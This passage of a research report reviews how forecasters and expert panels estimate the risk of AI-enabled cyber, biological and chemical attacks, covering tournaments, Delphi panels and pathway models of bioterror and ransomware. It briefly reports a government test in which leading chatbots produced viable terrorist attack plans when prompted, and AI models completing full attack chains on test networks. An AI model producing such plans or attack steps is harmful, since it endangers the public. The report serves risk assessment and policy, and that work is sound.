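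The pre-mortem also includes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. Forecasters can score them only after such an attack, and only if investigators find out which model the attacker used and how. The attack may never happen. If it does, it would settle most of the predictions together, so nine correct predictions would be much weaker evidence of skill than correct predictions about nine separate attacks.

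Casper told Pazzanese that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This prediction is hard to get wrong as worded, because the main possibility it excludes is a closed model with good safeguards, and hardly anyone would call the safeguards good after an attack. Forecasters could test it properly by defining "poorly safeguarded" in advance, for instance as having safeguards that outside testers had publicly defeated before the attack.

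A question cluster could provide some answers sooner. The questions below are illustrations and not among the nine predictions.

| Question | When forecasters could score it |
|---|---|
| Was the model in the first major attack open-weight? | After an attack, once investigators identify the model |
| Had outside testers publicly defeated its safeguards? | After an attack, once investigators identify the model |
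| Will a government body report by the end of 2027 that a leading closed model helped its testers plan a chemical attack? | By the end of 2027 |
| Will a court convict somebody by the end of 2028 of using an open-weight model to plan a terrorist cyberattack? | By the end of 2028 |

Evidence on the third question appeared within weeks of the pre-mortem. On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. This finding, cited in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), makes the route through a poorly safeguarded closed model more credible, but it is weak evidence of whether terrorists will take that route.

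The plans included mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. Juelich, who also co-wrote the pre-mortem, interviewed former members of Boko Haram who said that the group had begun using AI years earlier. CTC Sentinel (2026) published an argument that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and Breaking Defense (2026) published a call for AI companies to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. If a group used a chatbot to plan a truck bombing that killed 60 people, the attack would pass the pre-mortem's threshold for a major event but would not resolve any of the nine predictions, which cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

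## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels show

In forecasting tournaments, thousands of people predict events whose outcomes will be known within months, so researchers can score the predictions without waiting for a major attack. Tournaments provide the best evidence on who forecasts accurately and what helps people do so, but little of that evidence concerns events as rare as severe misuse. Experts on panels answer questions about severe misuse directly, but there is usually no way to check their answers.

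### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years. The project also ran an experiment by randomly assigning volunteers to different working conditions.

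In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) analysed those two years. The 199 questions included whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. They stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasters could change their answers until a question closed.

Some volunteers received about 45 minutes of training on how to use base rates, average several estimates and avoid common biases. Some volunteers worked alone, and others discussed the questions online in teams. After the first year, the project put the 60 best performers, called superforecasters, in five teams.

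The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. Mellers and colleagues used the original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
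| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training reduced the score of people working alone by 8% (lower scores are better). Compared with untrained individuals, untrained teams scored 18% lower, trained teams 28% lower and superforecasters 51% lower. The superforecasters also had unusually able teammates, so selection doesn't account for their whole lead. Luck doesn't explain it either, because lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) found that the superforecasters did not fall back in either of two successive years.

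Timing affected accuracy about as much as skill did. Superforecasters in a question's first week scored about the same as untrained individuals in its last week. Untrained individuals in the first week did little better than someone who always says 50%.

The size of the gains depends on the analysis. Over all four years, training improved scores by 6–12%, and Medical Xpress (2015) reported that teams had an advantage of about 10%. The project also used an algorithm to combine people's forecasts, giving more weight to those who had been accurate and updated often. The algorithm then moved the average further from 50%, because an average of many partly informed forecasts tends to be too close to 50%. The best version, applied to small teams of superforecasters, beat the combined forecast of all participants by about 10%.

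*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* disputes the benefits of teams and training. It re-analysed data from the first two years with a model that estimates each person's underlying ability. Once it controlled for other variables, the effects of teams and training shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. It also found that superforecasters differed from others in how strategically they responded, which makes the source of their accuracy hard to identify. Mellers and colleagues had found that the effects remained after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions people chose and for when and how often people forecast. Some people clearly forecast much better than others, but it is less clear that an organisation can produce the same accuracy by training its staff and putting them in teams.

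### Conditions that new kinds of misuse do not meet

Participants in the tournament learned within months whether they had been right and could compare their scores on leaderboards. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that tournaments are a poor fit for extreme risks because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

The tournament also had enough questions for luck to average out. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) drew on more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people. There are few questions to forecast about severe misuse, and one advance in AI could settle several of them at once.

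Most of the tournament's questions had usable base rates. Of the principles that trained forecasters reported using, comparison with past cases was the most clearly linked to accuracy. A forecaster facing a new kind of attack has to do without such comparisons or borrow a base rate from cases that may not be comparable.

Rare AI misuse also involves lower probabilities than most forecasting research covers. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. Skill at telling 40% from 60% may not help forecasters tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

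Common forms of misuse meet these conditions much better. Fraud losses and counts of serious cyber incidents come out every year, and figures from earlier years are available for both. A tournament could identify good forecasters of these figures within a year or two.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to extend tournaments to extreme risks with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made individual forecasts, then worked in teams and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

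The most striking errors were about AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
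| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so this was closer to one mistake than to four. It is still serious for forecasts of misuse, because people who expect slow progress will also expect new forms of misuse to arrive late. The forecasters were not sceptical of all technology, since both groups expected direct air capture to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide in 2024 as it did.

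Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule will always predict no attack when the attack would be the first of its kind.

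The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggested that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. Anyone commissioning a forecast of misuse should therefore compare the panel's median with a trend extrapolation.

The institute had hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to judge whose long-run views to trust. It found almost no correlation between that accuracy and how high people thought the risks by 2100 were. Morris, writing with the institute, notes that experts and superforecasters often agreed about the short run even when they disagreed strongly about extinction. The outcomes of the short-run questions therefore could not show which group was right about extinction. Participants also argued with each other during the tournament, but they disagreed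 about extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning.

### The tournament's bioweapons questions

The tournament asked separately about attacks by states and by non-state groups, with thresholds of 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Williams and the institute, forecasters disagreed about whether to count only confirmed attacks, or also attempts, suspected attacks and cases where a group would have used a weapon if it could have obtained one. Most counted only events that would have met the question's exact terms. This gave a base rate of zero for every type of attack except state attacks killing at least 1,000 people, where they could count Japan's use of bioweapons against China in the Second World War.

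With so little history, forecasters relied on arguments about motive and technology. Many doubted that anyone would choose a biological weapon, which is hard to develop and impossible to aim, when bombs and bullets are available. Others replied that indiscriminate killing might appeal to a group that wants to kill everyone, and that technology would make pathogens easier to engineer.

Experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar estimates for bioweapons attacks and laboratory leaks. But the median biorisk expert put the chance of human extinction from any pathogen by 2100 at 1.01%, more than 80 times the median superforecaster's 0.012%. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimate to the specific routes, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own. The experts' median is poor evidence of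 what the field believes, because only seven biorisk experts answered the extinction question and the institute had recruited some of its experts for their interest in existential risk.

The organisers also kept questions about the most severe biological risks out of the main tournament because written discussion of them might have given somebody dangerous ideas. Participants answered those questions in a survey without explaining their reasoning, so nobody could examine or challenge it.

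### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

A later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, focused more directly on AI and biology. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters on the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about troubleshooting experiments.

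Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts' forecast has not necessarily risen to 1.5%. When they answered, passing the test early would have suggested that AI was advancing much faster than they thought and could probably do many other things. They may have concluded instead that the test was easier than it looked. The institute's next survey supports this second explanation. After o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is only rough because the panel was different and the definition slightly broader, including outbreaks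 that caused $1 trillion in damage.

Parry and colleagues could also check forecasts against a result from Active Site, a non-profit organisation that had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. Some novices could use only the internet, while the others could also use AI models from mid-2025.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
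| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The two results correspond to about five people and four people, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, but it is strong evidence against the effect most respondents expected. Superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and virologists' the least, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

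Forecasters therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a novice in the lab. Raising every forecast about AI to correct the first error would have made the second one worse.

The 2025 study's results on safeguards were more encouraging. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. Both figures are the same experts' beliefs, and nobody has tested these measures against such an attack. But comparing the figures gives policymakers an estimate of how much a particular decision would change the risk, which a single overall probability can't.

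### Harm events and cybercrime

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks experts, superforecasters and the public new questions in successive waves. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median answers of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, and one in four that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives an overall probability of roughly 31–35% by 2035 and 16–18% by 2031.

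These forecasts cover accidents as well as misuse. Respondents most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They considered deliberate weaponisation and transport accidents less likely. They were not asked how much of the 62% to assign to each cause, which a forecaster would need to know to estimate the risk of misuse.

The panel's cybercrime forecasts are more directly related to misuse and can be checked much sooner. Losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The table gives the median expert's forecasts.

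| Year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Even with rapid progress, experts expected losses to grow by about 22% a year, more slowly than the 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. If that trend continued, losses would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The trend rests on only two data points, and growth may slow as the total gets larger. But trend extrapolation beat individual forecasters in the XPT, which is a reason to suspect that the panel's figures are too low. The totals also include crimes committed without AI and depend on how many victims report them.

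### MIT's Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher estimates for a much shorter period. The estimates come from a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included academics, government policymakers, staff of AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies. Each rated the severity only of risks within their expertise.

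The category closest to severe misuse covers people using AI for cyberattacks, weapons development or mass harm. On average, experts gave it a 21% chance of catastrophic results by late 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures, and 12% if they took practical, cost-effective ones. Catastrophic results included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

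The 21% is hard to reconcile with the AI panel's answers, which imply a lower probability by 2031 for AI-driven harm from any cause, even with a threshold of only 50 deaths. The MIT definition includes political harms, which may explain part of the difference. MIT also used means, while the AI panel used medians. If nine experts say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% but the mean is 13.5%.

Dividing AI risk into 24 categories may also have raised the estimates, as listing separate routes to an attack does. Experts gave 18 of the categories at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because the risks are probably correlated and they did not ask experts for a combined probability. They describe their figures as summaries of expert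 belief, not calibrated frequencies. Like the survey of weapons experts that US Senator Richard Lugar published in 2005, the study is better evidence of what worries experts than of how often such events will occur.

### Judging very small probabilities

In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eight forecasters with strong records estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London during the next month. Their estimates ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 in a million, a spread of six orders of magnitude (Samotsvety, 2022). Five of the eight belonged to Samotsvety, the forecasting group that published the estimates. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gives slightly wider limits and puts the spread at seven orders of magnitude.

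Samotsvety's combined estimate from eight answers was 24 in a million when it left out the highest and lowest, and 3.1 in a million when it included them, so this choice changed the result by a factor of about eight. The group used the higher figure, which it equated to losing about ten hours of life, and did not recommend leaving the city.

Morris explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen, but overestimate its probability once somebody asks them to think about it.

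A record with no attacks does little to correct these errors. If the yearly chance of an attack were 1 in a million, a century without one would be only 1.1 times as likely as if the chance were 1 in 1,000.

Tiny estimates also depend on the argument behind them being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that the full probability of an event X, given an argument A, is

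P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong, in which case the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. To defend an extremely low estimate, a forecaster has to show that the reasoning behind it is correspondingly reliable.

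Misuse forecasts have the same wide spread. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but the middle half of estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, that range is the difference between five expected deaths and 1,000. Carnegie found similar disagreement in its own workshops on nuclear escalation, and argues that forecasting is useful partly because it exposes such differences and helps people find their causes.

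### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method is the usual way to combine experts' judgements without letting the most senior or confident person dominate. Experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and revise their answers over several rounds. This can remove disagreements caused by misreading the question while preserving real ones.

The Good Judgment Project came close to testing this idea. In its first year, some people worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. Among those with probability training, this group's average score in the middle weeks was 0.34 (lower is better), compared with 0.36 for people who worked alone without seeing other forecasts and 0.30 for teams. Seeing the forecasts helped a little and discussion helped more, although the later re-analysis casts doubt on the benefit of teams. The questions were all about ordinary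 politics. If experts on a Delphi panel converge on a forecast of severe misuse, their agreement doesn't show that the forecast is right.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a variant of the Delphi method called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess, which is meant to reduce overconfidence and also shows readers how unsure the experts are. Researchers have begun to replace the experts with language models, as in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that groups of human experts disagree so much that even the human baseline is uncertain.

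### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke's "classical method" gives more weight to experts who have judged uncertainty well on test questions. These questions come from the same field as the real ones, and the organisers know the answers or will soon learn them. For each question, experts give a median and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true answer. The method scores experts on calibration, which is how well their stated probabilities match the true answers, and on how narrow their ranges are. It multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

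Suppose one expert's ranges contain the truth on nine test questions out of ten, and another's contain it on only four. If the first expert puts the chance of an attack at 0.5% and the second puts it at 5%, a simple average gives 2.75%. Cooke's method would give an answer close to 0.5%, because it gives the first expert much more weight.

Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on test questions works if that accuracy carries over to the real ones. It did within the Good Judgment Project, where the best forecasters of one year were the best again the next. Weighting may help less over longer horizons. In the XPT, weighting participants by their short-run accuracy would have done little to settle their disagreement about risks by 2100. In Parry and colleagues' study, which is closer to misuse, the 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared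 with 0.3% for all participants. Giving those 15 all the weight would have lowered the estimate by only about 40%, and the middle half of their answers still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

### Comparison with known small risks

Few people intuitively grasp the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Morris suggests asking forecasters whether an event is more or less likely than a familiar risk, such as being struck by lightning, rather than for a numerical probability. The institute planned to test whether skilled forecasters answer such questions consistently, and whether their answers are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities. The method is reasonable, but there is no evidence for it until such tests show an improvement.

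Comparisons can still reveal contradictions. A given American has roughly a one in a million chance of being struck by lightning each year. Someone who puts the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at one in 10 million a year, but also considers it more likely than that lightning strike, has to change one of the two answers, though the comparison does not show which.

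## Splitting an attack into steps that can be estimated

People's direct estimates of the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic can differ by several orders of magnitude. A pathway model splits the attack into steps that are easier to estimate. The analyst estimates the chance of each step from whatever evidence exists, then multiplies the estimates.

The approach comes from engineering. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use it on a large scale to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. Reactor engineers could list most of the ways a plant might fail, but attackers adapt and may find a method that nobody has listed.

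### Attempts, success and harm

Most pathway models of misuse have the same general form:

risk = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attack a group of hospitals 200 times a year, 1% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $3 million. The expected loss is $6 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attacks and raises the success rate to 1.5%, the expected loss triples to $18 million. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) measures AI's contribution by subtracting the loss without AI from the loss with it, which gives $12 million in this example. It also adjusts the result for how a company releases its model, since attackers can do more with a model they can download and modify than with one the company controls.

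An attack usually has several steps, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. Suppose one person in ten could complete the first step and one in ten could complete the second. If the two skills are unrelated, 1% of people could complete both, but if the same people have both skills, 10% could.

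Some steps can be completed in more than one way. Suppose an intruder can get into a network by phishing, which works 10% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. If the intruder tries both and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. A model that includes only one route underestimates the risk, and Anterola and colleagues warn that models of biological attacks can make this mistake.

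A single hard step can limit how much AI help with the other steps raises an attack's chance of success. If an attack has five steps that each have a 90% chance of success and one that has a 1% chance, the whole attack has a 0.6% chance. An AI system that made the five easy steps certain to succeed would raise the attack's chance only to 1%, while one that raised the hard step's chance to 10% would raise it to 5.9%. A company therefore learns most from testing whether its model helps with the hardest step.

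### How errors compound

When each factor has a range, the result needs one too. Analysts usually calculate it with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor, favoring values the analyst considers more likely, then multiplies them together, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle result is the median, and the middle 90% of results give a 90% range.

Suppose a model multiplies six independent factors, and each has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of its estimate. If the errors are lognormal, meaning they form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3^√6, or about 15, of its estimate. For an estimate of 1% a year, the 90% range would be 0.07% to 15%.

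The range is no wider than this because some estimates are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. If all six estimates are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 3^6, or 729. This could happen if one analyst estimated every factor and consistently overrated what AI can do. The simulation would not reveal the problem, because it uses whatever degree of independence the analyst specifies.

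A few of the simulation runs also produce very large numbers, which makes the mean in this example almost four times the median. A company comparing the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent needs the mean.

### Righetti's model of lone-attacker epidemics

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies this approach to an event that has never happened. Its model estimates the yearly chance that one to five people, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, will start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model has six parameters, and the first four differ between groups of people. The table shows the central estimates for attackers who have no help from AI. Multiplying these estimates gives the totals in the fourth and last rows.

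| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| O: share of those who would also succeed outside one | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could carry out an attack | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
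| R: number who would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |

The expected number of attacks is therefore about 0.0077 a year, or one every 130 years. The fifth parameter, E, is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20%. This gives a 0.15% chance of an epidemic each year. The sixth, D, is the number of deaths in such an epidemic, about 2.5 million.

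Righetti's summary tables label O as the share of people "caught or stopped", but the main text defines it as the share who get through. The main text's definition fits the arithmetic, because O is 65% for PhDs, and 65% of the 33,000 who could succeed in a laboratory is about the 22,000 who could carry out an attack. For the other two groups, O is 50% in the text, 33% in one summary table and 26% in the detailed calculation. Using 50% would raise the yearly risk only from 0.15% to 0.19%.

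PhDs make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model but account for about three quarters of the risk. They are more likely to succeed, and Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely as other science graduates to try. Without AI, the estimated risk therefore depends mainly on how often members of a small group of experts attempt mass murder.

The simulation's 100,000 runs give a median of 0.15% a year and a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%, which may be too narrow. That range spans a factor of 70, while the range for R alone spans a factor of 100 in the two more qualified groups. This suggests the simulation drew each group's willingness to attack separately, so a high value for one could offset a low value for another. But a widely publicised attack could make all three groups more willing at once.

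### Why multiplying the rounded values gives a different answer

Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, but the simulation gives a median of 2,000. The main reason is that the multiplication combines a median, 0.15%, with a number close to a mean, 2.5 million, so the result is neither the median nor the mean number of deaths a year. A lognormal distribution with Righetti's 90% range for deaths, 100,000 to 10 million, has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million.

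Adding the three groups causes a similar problem, because the median of a sum generally differs from the sum of the medians. Rounding matters too, since the three rough estimates behind E (40%, 50% and 80%) multiply to 16%, not 20%.

Righetti calls the 2,000 figure expected deaths, but it is the median of the simulated values, which have a 90% range of 146 to 35,000. A lognormal distribution with about that median and range would have a mean of roughly 8,000, so a cost-benefit calculation based on 2,000 would probably undervalue safeguards.

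### What changes when AI helps

The main AI scenario assumes that, in a randomised trial, a model raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. It also assumes that the model helps them write attack plans that an expert panel rates as satisfactory. With no new safeguards, the estimated chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0% a year. The median estimates from the reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, were somewhat lower.

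| Yearly chance of an epidemic (90% range) | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Reviewers' medians | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Some also gave ranges for the same parameter that did not overlap.

The estimates with and without AI share several inputs, so the overlap between their ranges does not mean that AI might make no difference. If the true value of E were half of what Righetti assumes, for example, both estimates would fall by half and the ratio between them would stay the same.

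The trial result accounts for only part of the increase. The next table shows the effect of making Righetti's changes one at a time, using the central estimates. The total is slightly above the simulated median.

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| L rises from 1% to 11% for science and engineering graduates | 0.47% |
| L doubles to 40% for PhDs and rises to 1% for everyone else | 0.68% |
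| R doubles for everyone except PhDs | 1.13% |

Only the first change comes from the trial. The others follow from the assumptions that a model able to help graduates would also help other people, and that more people would try if they expected to succeed. Both assumptions are plausible, but together they account for about two thirds of the increase. O stays the same because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly cancels out the lower ability of the people who now get that far.

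Because the factors multiply, the effect of each change depends on the changes made before it. Doubling R before AI helps anyone would add only 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.45 when it comes last. Righetti found the same pattern for graduates. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only their laboratory success was raised, to 10%, and below 33,000 when only their willingness was raised, to one in a million. Raising both brought expected deaths above 100,000. A company that tests only what its model can do may therefore underestimate the danger if the model also makes attacks more attractive.

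### SaferAI's method for cyber risk

The research organisation SaferAI developed a similar method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. It has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario by combining a type of attacker, target and method. One scenario is a criminal group using ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against a small company.
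2. Split the risk into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker each year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The probability of success is the product of up to 14 stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
3. Estimate each factor without AI, using incident data and case studies. A security expert reviews the results.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what AI can do. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard tests: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, which is based on 40 real software vulnerabilities.
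5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve problems up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

The fifth step takes the most work. The small-company ransomware model has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert made 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each. They did this twice, with a group discussion in between. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each simulation run draws all the factors from the same expert's estimates, so if that expert is pessimistic about everything, the errors accumulate instead of cancelling out.

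The nine experts covered only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the estimates came from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to respond as five security experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked these estimates for implausible values.

### Results from the nine models

AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs. The reason given in the simulated experts' rationales was that AI could already research victims and write personalised emails. AI sometimes brought in more attackers, sometimes made attacks more likely to succeed, and sometimes increased the damage, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The estimated damage was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every problem in both benchmarks.

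In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts' rationale was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that part of this reduction came from how the simulated experts gave their ranges.

Suppose the baseline estimate of an attack's damage has a low of $1 million, a best guess of $2 million and a high of $20 million. The distribution used for such quantities has a mean of (low + 4 × best guess + high)/6, which here is $4.8 million. If a simulated expert lowers only the high, to $4 million, the mean falls to $2.2 million. The risk appears to have more than halved, although the best guess has not changed.

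The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system and that defenders do not respond. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. The figures are more useful for comparing attacks, though even a comparison is risky if the simulated experts are more biased in some scenarios than in others.

### Language models as simulated experts

Both the human panel and the simulated one estimated the small-company ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared directly. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and by at most 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the human panel's.

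These differences also compound, because the model multiplies three quantities: attackers, attempts per attacker and damage. If the simulated experts' estimates were 70% lower for all three, their total would be 2.7% (0.3³) of the human experts' total. The actual gap was smaller, but the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could still be more than ten times the simulated one. If the simulated experts had the same bias in the other eight scenarios, those results are too low.

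The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. All five were the same AI model playing different roles, so their agreement may reflect shared errors rather than accuracy. They sometimes estimated a smaller effect for an AI that could solve harder problems, even though they had been told it could still solve all the easier ones.

The human panel had problems as well. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Nobody knows the true values, so comparing the two panels shows that they disagree but not which was closer. Simulated experts can fill in thousands of estimates at low cost. But until researchers have tested them on questions with known answers, a human panel should check at least the factors that affect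 the result most.

### The data for cyber and for biology

Cyber models can start from many real attacks. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, so a model based on reported losses alone would start far too low.

Researchers can also watch AI systems attempt whole attacks on test networks. Two models released in April 2026 have completed all 32 steps required on one such network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. None of the earlier models that Anterola and colleagues list had done so. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, since two successes are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%. Success on a test network also doesn't directly show how often real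 attacks would succeed.

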